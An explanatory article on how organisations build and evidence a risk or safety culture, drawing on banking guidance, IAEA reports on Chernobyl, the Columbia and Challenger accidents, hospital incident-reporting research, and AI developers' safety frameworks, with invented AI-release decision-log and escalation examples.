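# Risk management culture in organisations and AI labs: how it is built and what records can show

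## What a risk management culture is and which records bear on it

An organisation's risk management culture, or risk culture, is the shared habits its people have for noticing, discussing, reporting and acting on risks. People usually call it safety culture where the main danger is physical harm or a major accident. The idea comes from nuclear power. Other industries, including banking, adopted it, and researchers now apply it to companies that develop advanced AI.

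The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks and their supervisors, defines risk culture separately from risk management. Risk management means the processes by which a bank identifies, measures, limits, controls and reports its material risks. Risk culture means the norms, attitudes and behaviours that shape the day-to-day decisions managers and staff make about risk. A company can write the processes down in a month, but if it keeps the required documents without changing daily practice, the result is formal compliance.

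*A Guide to Defining, Embedding and Managing Risk Culture* (CRO Forum, 2017) describes a case from one of Australia's largest banks. In 2004 the bank announced losses of 360 million Australian dollars from unauthorised currency trading by four employees, who had hidden the losses. The bank had risk limits and supervision to stop positions of that size. According to the Forum, a "culture of profit-driven morality" on the trading desk mattered more than anything in writing.

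### Chernobyl and the term "safety culture"

The term "safety culture" first appeared in September 1986, in a report on that April's Chernobyl nuclear accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The report did not define the term. Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as the combination of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues are the top priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". This definition covered only nuclear plants, but by 2016 the agency was using a version without that limit, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces. There is still no single agreed definition. *What is safety culture?*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, lists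 several, including "the way we do things around here".

The panel's second report on the accident, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shows most clearly what it meant by a missing safety culture. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor should slow the reaction. In the Chernobyl design, each rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983. Nobody corrected the rods or compensated for the flaw, and nobody followed up whatever information went out to the other plants. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused that accident.

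The panel could not establish for certain that the rods set off the explosion, but thought this hardly mattered because people had known for years about a defect that could have done so. Someone had noticed the risk, but the later habits of reporting it and acting on it failed. The panel added that Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but the authorities did not enforce them. It found the same lack of safety culture among designers, builders and regulators as among the plant's operators.

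The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) later turned this into a rough scale with three stages. At the first stage, an organisation treats safety as a demand from outside and relies on rules alone. At the second, good safety performance becomes one of its own goals, and at the third, its people assume they can always improve. Organisations may mix features of all three stages, so the scale works better for self-diagnosis than for ranking.

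### What an organisation displays, professes and takes for granted

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's *Organizational Culture* (1990) offers a way to think about the gap between what an organisation writes down and what it does. Schein defines culture as what a group learns as it solves its problems and then teaches newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Culture appears at three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can observe, such as the office layout and the dress code. Values are what members profess when asked why they do things. Basic assumptions lie beneath these, and members take them so much for granted that they rarely discuss them.

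At a company whose policy lets any engineer halt a product launch, the policy document is an artifact. If managers sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first, that is a professed value. The assumption is what every engineer expects to happen to the career of someone who halts a launch, and this expectation will probably decide whether anyone does.

Schein classed company records and annual reports as artifacts, which he called "palpable but hard to decipher accurately". An outsider can see that one firm keeps more formal minutes than another without learning why, or what the minutes mean to the people who write them. Schein didn't think questionnaires solved the problem, because their designers must guess in advance which questions matter in that organisation. An investigator does better by comparing what people claim with what they do, then working with insiders to find the assumption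 that would explain the inconsistencies.

A group needs some stability and shared history before it has a culture, so a young company with high staff turnover may not have one. Units of one organisation can also have conflicting cultures, so good records from one department are weak evidence about another.

### What embedding involves

An organisation embeds a risk culture by arranging work so that people keep up its habits even when they are busy. This begins with giving each risk an owner, a named person answerable for managing it. Under the IAEA's 1991 report, managers document each person's responsibilities in enough detail to prevent ambiguity, then read all the definitions together to find gaps, overlaps and shared duties. AI developers have started to assign such roles in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which risks they test for and what they will do at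 given levels of capability. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five of these frameworks with international risk management standards. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group, but most of the frameworks were vague about whether the people responsible would get the resources to do the job, or did not address it.

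Owners also need a regular meeting where they can challenge proposals, which means questioning them on grounds of risk with a real chance of changing them. The Basel Committee expects the chair of a bank's board to encourage critical discussion and to make sure that members can voice dissent before a decision. Challenge is difficult once a group is committed to a launch date, so the CRO Forum recommends setting the "go" and "no-go" criteria in advance. Ziosi and colleagues also want the possible outcomes set before the test results arrive, so that everyone knows the company may proceed, strengthen its safeguards, stop development or withhold the release.

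Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to stop or change the activity. It is needed when a concern can't wait for the meeting, or when the people there lack the power to deal with it. Escalation depends on a trigger that staff can recognise, and on psychological safety, the belief within a team that people can raise a problem or admit an error without being punished. The Basel Committee's guidelines make the board responsible for protecting staff who raise concerns, and cover concerns raised with the bank's supervisor as well as those raised internally.

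Pay and promotion can undo a risk management culture. At Wells Fargo, the American bank, employees under heavy pressure from managers to sell opened accounts that customers had not authorised, while central control staff deferred to the business units. The CRO Forum reports that the bank later abolished its sales goals. The IAEA's experts had asked nuclear operators not to base incentives on output alone. They also saw a signal in how managers talk to staff about a restart delayed for safety reasons.

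The same experts thought that training should teach people the consequences of a mistake as well as how to carry out the procedure, and that simulator sessions should draw on difficulties operators have really had. Learning from incidents depends on balanced discipline, in which managers punish gross negligence and repeated failure, but never in a way that teaches people to hide errors. The experts thought it a good sign when staff began to report errors with no apparent consequences, including near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Bank supervisors look for much the same things. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the four indicators in the Financial Stability Board's guidance (2014) as tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives.

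### Running, monitoring and assurance

Most large companies divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence, or the three lines. At an AI company, the first line would be the team that trains and ships a model, which takes the risk and stays responsible for it. The second line would be specialists who test the model, monitor the risk and challenge the first line's plans. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what they claim and reports to the board. It provides assurance, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines as a statement intended to raise confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, measured against established criteria.

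The distinction between the second and third lines is easy to blur, but it matters a lot when reading records. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. Auditors stay independent by making no such decisions and by refusing to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. A safety team's report that its own tests were adequate is therefore monitoring, even if the team is honest. It becomes assurance when someone who had no part in the tests has checked them.

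Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that the leading AI companies should set up such a third line. Auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors recognising practices that don't work. Assurance in the field was still largely confined to narrow technical areas more than two years later, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). An outsider may know a fair amount about how a model performed in tests but very little about how the company handled the results.

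### The records

Each kind of record has its own purpose, and evidence about culture is mostly a by-product.

| Record | What people make it for | What it may reveal about habits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | To let others reconstruct who chose what, and why | Whether objections ever alter a decision |
| Review minutes | To give an account of what a board, committee or review meeting heard and decided | What information reached the room, and who questioned it |
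| Incident report | To set out what went wrong, or nearly did, with causes and response | Whether staff report freely, and how far investigators look beyond the last person involved |
| Corrective-action list | To follow each fix to an owner and a date | Whether fixes get finished |
| Risk register | To list known risks with their owners and ratings | Whether ratings move when evidence does |
| Audit or outside review | To tell the board whether controls work | How managers respond to unwelcome findings |
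| Training record | To show who has completed which course | Very little, unless the course changes after incidents |

An AI developer's safety framework belongs in a separate category from these records. In Schein's terms it is a professed value, and an investigator can use it as a standard for assessing the other documents.

The Basel Committee suggests that the minutes of a bank's full board include dissenting opinions. Its matching suggestion for committees, where much of the detailed argument about risk takes place, mentions recommendations and decisions but not dissent. A committee could therefore follow the suggestion and leave no record that anyone had disagreed. The IAEA's experts counted the thoroughness of reviews after an event and the strength of the corrective response among the important indicators of a safety culture. Their other indicators included the number of pending work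 orders and how long safety systems stay out of service.

Here is an invented entry from a decision log, for the release of an AI model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 11 May, 16:20 |
| Decision | Release the model to business customers on 18 May, without the feature that lets it run commands on a customer's computer |
| Options | Full release; release without the feature; two-week delay |
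| Evidence | Misuse test of 6 May: the model complied with 3 of 400 harmful requests (limit: 4). Tests of the feature: 60 of 200 tasks complete |
| Objection | R. Okafor, safety testing: all 400 requests were in English, and the previous model did worse in other languages |
| Reply | L. Brandt, product: agreed. Okafor's team will run 100 requests in each of five more languages by 16 May |
| Decider | M. Sato, head of research |
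| Reopen if | The model complies with more than one request in any of the five languages, or a customer reports a confirmed bypass within 30 days |

This entry is useful because an outsider could check much of it. They could find out whether the five-language tests took place by 16 May. If the model complied with four harmful requests in Portuguese, they could also look for a second entry reopening the decision. Okafor can confirm or dispute the wording of the objection. The entry doesn't show whether Okafor first put it more strongly, or whether a colleague had a more serious worry and didn't raise it.

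An escalation rule can be much shorter. This one is also invented:

> If a model under test reaches any computer or account outside its test environment, whoever notices must phone the on-call safety director within 30 minutes. The director can stop the test.

The trigger is an event that people can see, so a junior tester doesn't have to decide whether a concern is serious enough to wake a director, as a rule about "serious concerns" would require. The time limit lets an investigator compare the system's log of the event with the record of the call.

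### Who writes the records

The IAEA's experts expected everyone in the nuclear industry to read their account of a good safety culture and say they already did all this. They therefore proposed looking for tangible signs of the attitudes behind such a culture and using those signs to test the attitudes. But the organisation under examination produces most of the signs, and its staff choose what to minute, how to word an objection and which events count as incidents. The CRO Forum warned that without visible support from executives, evidence of a risk culture comes out of a "tick-box exercise" and may have little to do with daily behaviour. Outside demands for evidence can add to the temptation to produce records for show, and AI companies now face such demands through rules such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The same minutes and logs can therefore document a culture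 or substitute for one, a problem that research on formal compliance has also described.

The report that coined the term "safety culture" had this problem, because it relied on an account of Chernobyl from the state that designed, ran and regulated the plant. Soviet experts gave that account, the first to be published, at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, and blamed the operators almost entirely. INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, found the explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. According to the group's 1992 report, it was told in Vienna that the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed at the time. It was not told about the defect in the control rods. The reactor's design documents gave a negative value, in steady operation, for the coefficient that describes how the reaction responds to steam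 in the core, but later studies found it to be positive. INSAG revised its published verdict only in 1992, after two further Soviet committees had reviewed the evidence. It still judged some of the operators' actions harshly, but shifted much of the emphasis to the reactor's design and the system of regulation.

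## NASA and the Columbia accident: concerns that did not reach a decision

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia investigators could compare the official minutes with e-mails, running logs and recordings of the same meetings, which INSAG could not do after Chernobyl. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces many of these records. Engineers had seen the foam strike within a day of launch, and managers received three separate requests for photographs of the wing.

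### Three requests for a photograph

Analysts who review film of every launch spotted the strike on the morning of 17 January. No camera gave a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. They e-mailed the film clip around NASA and its contractors, and Bob Page, who led the group, asked for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

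At 4:28 that afternoon, before any analysis had begun, an engineer logged the shuttle managers' decision that work on the problem could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and it predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the base of each tile. But the test pieces had measured 3 cubic inches at most, the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as big, and the engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before.

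NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the strike, co-led by the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha. Under standing procedures, it should have become a "tiger team", with defined duties and a place in the shuttle programme's chain of command. It never got that status, and no manager took charge of its work. The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, made decisions about the flight. Programme rules required the management team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days.

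| Request | Route | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January, Bob Page, for the film analysts | In person to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale phoned a military contact on 22 January; Ham stopped the work |
| 21 January, Bob White, a contractor's manager, for staff on the assessment team | By phone to Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin asked the military what a photograph would take; Ham stopped this too |
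| 21 January, Rodney Rocha, for the whole assessment team | By e-mail to Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack replied the next day that shuttle managers were not asking for outside help |

Before stopping the work on 22 January, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the photograph. None did, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The team mistook the cancellation for a final answer to Rocha's e-mail. Its other head had heard that only a "mandatory need" would change the decision, but most members could not tell investigators what that meant. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the photographs it needed to find out how bad.

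Rocha drafted an e-mail in which he called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioned the NASA safety posters that encouraged staff to speak up. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, later explaining that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the photograph through her own channels. Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to refuse. Other members of the team told investigators they had feared ridicule, a sign of low psychological safety.

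The Board counted at least eight missed opportunities besides the three requests. The first was on 19 January, when Rocha asked whether the crew would inspect the wing and got no reply. On 21 January nobody asked an astronaut for the rest of his film of the discarded tank, and participants in a meeting with the government's imagery agency discussed a possible request but took no action. Three more opportunities came on 22 January. One was the call that Ham stopped, and in the other two a headquarters safety manager raised the question of getting a photograph with colleagues. One of those colleagues, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, deferred to the shuttle managers. The seventh was the mission operations offer on 23 January. The eighth was on 29 January, when a senior official accepted a military offer of photographs, but only at low priority, and nobody took any.

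It is uncertain whether a photograph would have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied a possible rescue and found that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of supplies to clean their air. The plan required a faultless launch, and NASA would have had to be certain about the damage before 22 January, the day Ham stopped the request for photographs. CBS News reported that Harold Gehman, the Board's chair, was unsure whether even the best spy satellites would have detected the damage. The rescue study had allowed for this by assuming that a photograph would be inconclusive and that astronauts would then inspect the wing on a spacewalk.

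### Four records of the same concern

On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain that analysis was. The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later, McCormack summarised it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides, though he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed, but nobody asked a technical question.

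Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, analysed one of the slides for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. A busy reader could easily take its title, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", as good news about the wing, but it referred to the choice of test models. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches (the team's estimate at the time) and the volume of the test piece as 3 cubic inches. Tufte suggested a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

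The records of the Mission Management Team's meeting that morning differ in how much they include. The recording has McCormack's caveats and Ham's questions. A log entry made within the hour mentions only that there was no safety issue and a good chance of tile repairs. The official minutes, which Ham and another manager signed, do not mention the debris, so someone who had only the minutes would assume that nobody had raised it. Even the recording doesn't fully show what the engineers wanted, because the assessment team had decided the day before to leave out a slide about the photographs.

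The e-mails can also be misread. On 26 January Rocha, the team's senior NASA engineer, wrote that the last piece of analysis had found no safety issue, which on its own looks like consent. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed with that conclusion, and all of them did. They also knew that most of the structural engineers still wanted photographs and had given up asking. They had accepted the calculation, but not necessarily the decision to do without better evidence.

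Ham did receive a clear warning. An hour after the cancellation, she asked by e-mail whether managers could say that foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO". He wrote that past reviews had never been able to rule out a catastrophe, and listed the panels on the wing's leading edge among the most critical areas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the senior managers had asked the right question and then done little to follow it up. Poor escalation therefore explains only part of the failure, since this warning had reached senior managers.

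### The night before Challenger

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, on 28 January 1986, when a joint sealed with rubber O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets soon after launch. The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the launch would take place in temperatures far below any they had data for. They raised this concern with NASA in a teleconference at 5:45 pm.

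Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall centre, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting the head of the shuttle programme. Stanley Reinartz, the manager above him, heard only some questions to look into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the decision not to escalate the matter was his.

In a second teleconference that evening, Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). Its managers then asked for a break to talk privately. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, had backed the engineers but reversed his position under pressure from NASA and his own management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Another vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed and faxed a recommendation to launch. The fax discussed the effects of cold on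 O-rings but omitted the 53-degree limit and the engineers' continuing objections. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the limit or the objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

NASA's review papers from before the Challenger accident also omitted a known concern. In 1985 NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the O-rings. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row without the knowledge of the officials above him. He testified that the readiness reviews had covered the O-ring concerns at every level. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reviewed several inches of readiness papers for the flight and found no mention of them.

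The Rogers Commission learned of the teleconference held before the Challenger launch from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had taken part. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes a complaint from the February 1986 hearings that too many people had said "maybe" or declined to vote. The speaker thought the process should make people take a stand and keep a record of it.

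### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation, the normalisation of deviance, that doesn't depend on anyone breaking the rules. A part behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers study the damage, decide that the shuttle can tolerate it and make a small fix, and the shuttle flies again. When it returns safely, they come to expect that level of damage. They compare the next case, which may be slightly worse, with the last one instead of the original design.

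NASA's specifications did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. The first known loss of foam from the part of the tank involved in the Columbia accident came in 1983. Staff repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the case without correcting the cause. In 1992, one office closed a similar case as an "accepted risk", while another ruled that it wasn't a safety issue.

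In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of the foam dented a booster. Film analysts wanted to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve before the next launch. Managers classed it as an "action", a lower status, and set a due date after the next launch. That date then slipped until after Columbia's flight. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam would stay on. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that it had come off on about one flight in ten, including two flights on which nobody had noticed.

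Vaughan found that NASA had carried out and documented its formal reviews before Challenger. The Commission had also found that staff followed the review procedure. But a complete file is poor evidence of a healthy culture, because NASA officially accepted each new level of damage through these reviews. An auditor checking one flight at a time would have found the right forms with the right signatures. NASA's growing tolerance of damage becomes visible only when someone reads the decisions in sequence and compares each with the original specification.

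The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Some evidence from Columbia supports this explanation. NASA's leaders had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. On 21 January 2003 Ham e-mailed that the argument for flying after the October foam loss "was lousy then and still is", although she had attended the meeting that accepted it. Most of her questions about the strike concerned the next shuttle flight, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. According to personal notes from 22 January, the programme did not want to spend resources on the photograph.

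Other evidence suggests that the managers were not deliberately gambling. A tile specialist they trusted had told them to expect a few damaged tiles and nothing worse. He was not an expert on the leading-edge panels, and nobody asked about that. In the summer of 2002, NASA had grounded the whole fleet over a defect it considered dangerous, even though this seriously disrupted the same schedule. After the accident, the programme's manager still publicly doubted that foam was to blame. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the roulette comparison because a player knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff did not see the risk that way when they assessed each launch.

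The documents indicate that the schedule influenced which questions managers pursued and that Ham did not challenge an argument she knew was weak. There is less support for the claim that managers would knowingly sacrifice lives to keep to the schedule. The grounding of the shuttle fleet in 2002 suggests they would not. None of the e-mails the Board printed comes from a manager who thought the crew would probably die, although this is weak evidence because few people would write that down.

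Vaughan's theory of normalisation fits the years before Columbia's launch very well, but it fits the flight itself less well. The Board found no record of growing concern about foam before the flight, whereas the booster engineers had left a record of growing concern about O-rings before the Challenger accident. During Columbia's flight, engineers classed the foam strike as outside their experience from the first day. Their later silence had more to do with rank and with the demand that they prove the shuttle unsafe. The Board consulted Vaughan, so its use of the theory isn't independent confirmation.

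### What NASA changed

CBS News reported that in March 2003 the imagery agency agreed to photograph shuttles in orbit regularly. This was probably the most reliable of the fixes, because engineers no longer had to persuade anyone that the images were needed.

Earlier reforms at NASA had not made its safety staff independent. The Challenger commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA set up an office in 1986, but without that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes they checked for funding. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 again found that safety staff lacked independence. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended meetings but said very little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended a technical authority with its own funding and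 no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority alone would grant waivers from technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly.

NASA later created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with funding independent of the projects they oversee. Its project management rules, NPR 7120.5, also set out a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can take the disagreement to the next level of management. If time allows, the two sides write a joint memo with the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendations. The manager's ruling goes into the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

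Under these rules, Rocha's unsent e-mail could have become a document that a named manager had to answer. But he would still have had to file it, and NASA already had an anonymous safety reporting system in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired a different practice in the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose leaders hold that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management must make the critical examination itself.

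The dissent procedure had been in place for years when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters on its first flight with astronauts in 2024. In February 2026, NASA classified that flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said the failures of decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware.

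## Hospital incident reports: why a higher count can be a good sign

The investigators of the shuttle accidents began with a known disaster and searched the records for earlier warnings. Hospital managers have to judge whether patients are safe from a steady stream of staff reports about wrong doses, falls and missed test results. A ward that files many reports is not necessarily less safe than one that files few, though it looks worse. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found evidence of this in the 1990s, although she had started by assuming roughly the opposite.

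### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Edmondson's 1996 paper opens with a nurse who found a bag of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, hung for a surgical patient who should have had heparin, which prevents clots. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams catch such errors sooner than others, and expected well-led teams to have fewer errors.

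Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, describes the study, which covered eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, and the rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. A separate survey about the units went to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

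The better-led units had more detected errors. The detected error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with their ratings of the unit's performance. (A correlation of 0 means two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they match exactly.) The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Edmondson concluded that detected error rates depend on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

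Two further results support this reading. The blind ranking of the units by openness closely matched their error rates, with one exception. Edmondson also split the errors by how the investigators had found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while those that the chart review had also picked up correlated at 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If well-led units had simply made more errors, the chart review should have found more errors in those units too.

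Eight units is a very small sample, though, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. The survey's most direct measure of willingness to report correlated at only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not significant either. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected, so it did not establish whether open units are safer.

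### Psychological safety

The 1996 paper referred to how safe staff felt discussing mistakes, an idea Edmondson later developed into psychological safety. A nurse deciding whether to report a wrong dose thinks about what happened to the last person who reported one. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes how managers in the study shaped what staff expected. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error felt treated like "a two-year-old who had been bad".

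Edmondson thought that a unit's climate reinforces itself, whether it encourages or discourages staff from reporting errors. A manager who punishes errors hears about fewer of them, so the unit has less to learn from, and its low count can be mistaken for good performance. Because the climate depends on particular doctors and nurse managers, a board that sees only the hospital's average can easily miss a ward where staff report few of their errors.

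Fear of reporting is fairly common. PSNet's *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (2015) summarises a survey of American veterans' hospitals in which a substantial minority of employees said they would not report an error. When the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) asked Edmondson whether removing this fear leads to fewer errors, she answered, "Ultimately yes, but not all by itself". Teams still have to catch and correct the errors.

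### Reporting rates across English hospitals

England has the data to test these ideas on a much larger scale. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that 148 hospital trusts had sent to a national database over about a decade. (A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals.) Its comparisons between trusts used the roughly 400,000 reports from 2011, when the median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

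| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
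| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 | No |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | No |

The survey correlations are in the same direction as Edmondson's, but they are weak. The strongest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how trusts rank on reporting, and survey answers have weaknesses of their own. Trusts with high reporting rates had more staff who said they had reported an incident in the past month (0.18), but not significantly more who said they had seen one (0.09), which fits Edmondson's explanation.

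The death rate is a crude test, since most people who die in hospital do not die of an error, but it does not support reading a high count as either a sign of danger or proof of safety. The litigation evidence is harder to use because the paper's abstract and regression tables are inconsistent. The abstract associates more reporting with fewer claims, but the tables show no significant link between claims and total reports. They also show that trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that caused harm. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety, which seems right given these figures.

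A change of software can also affect the number of incidents recorded. England replaced its old database with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, and closed the old one in June 2024. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares monthly averages before and after the switch. Recorded fatal incidents rose 128 per cent, from 558 a month to 1,273, while incidents with no harm rose 3.4 per cent. The agency thought actual harm was unlikely to have increased this much. Trusts using the old system had checked the grading before uploading reports in batches. The new system receives reports in real time, and some staff were still learning how to use it.

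NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* records 804,069 incident reports received from January to March 2026. Rates at acute trusts ranged from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days. Differences in safety are unlikely to explain all of that gap, and NHS England warns that a low rate may mean under-recording and a high one a more open culture. It also attributes the yearly growth in reports to a better recording culture. That is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it, and a health service that always explains a rise this way could overlook a real increase in harm. Regulators who collect incident reports from AI developers will have the same difficulty.

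### Estimating the events nobody reported

A second source of information can help managers interpret incident reports. Suppose that hospital A has 100 harmful events in a year and its staff report 80 of them, while hospital B has 200 and its staff report 40. The managers see only the reports, so A looks twice as dangerous as B, although it has half as many harmful events. Reviewers then search a set of patient records at each hospital, without looking at the incident reports, and find 50 harmful events at each.

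| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Events staff reported | 80 | 40 |
| Events the reviewers found | 50 | 50 |
| Events in both sources | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100 | 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200 |

The hospitals look equally safe on the review alone, but their staff had reported different shares of the events it found. At A, staff had already reported 40 of the reviewers' 50 events, or 80 per cent. If they report the same share of all events, their 80 reports imply a total of 100. At B, staff had reported only 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent, so their 40 reports imply a total of 200. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

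The method assumes the two sources are independent, meaning reviewers are just as likely to find an event that someone reported as one that nobody did. This is often false in a hospital. A serious fall is likely to appear in both the notes and an incident report, while a small dosing error may appear in neither. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. If 20 of B's events had turned up in both sources, the estimate would have been 100 and the two hospitals would have looked the same. The estimate is too high if staff tend to report events that they leave out of the notes.

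Small overlaps also make the estimate noisy. By chance, the reviewers at B could easily have found 7 or 13 of the reported events instead of 10, which would have made the estimate 286 or 154. Both sources must cover the same period and the same kinds of event, and someone has to match the entries correctly. Even when the total is doubtful, the reviewers have a list of specific events that staff did not report and can ask why.

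### What to look for besides the number

The share of reports that describe near misses and harmless errors is usually more informative than the total number of reports. Most of these events would have stayed unknown if staff had kept quiet, so a high share suggests people report freely. But many staff do not think near misses count. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes interviews with 12 clinicians at an Australian hospital. All 12 thought staff under-reported near misses, some did not regard a near miss as an error, and only two had reported any error in the past year.

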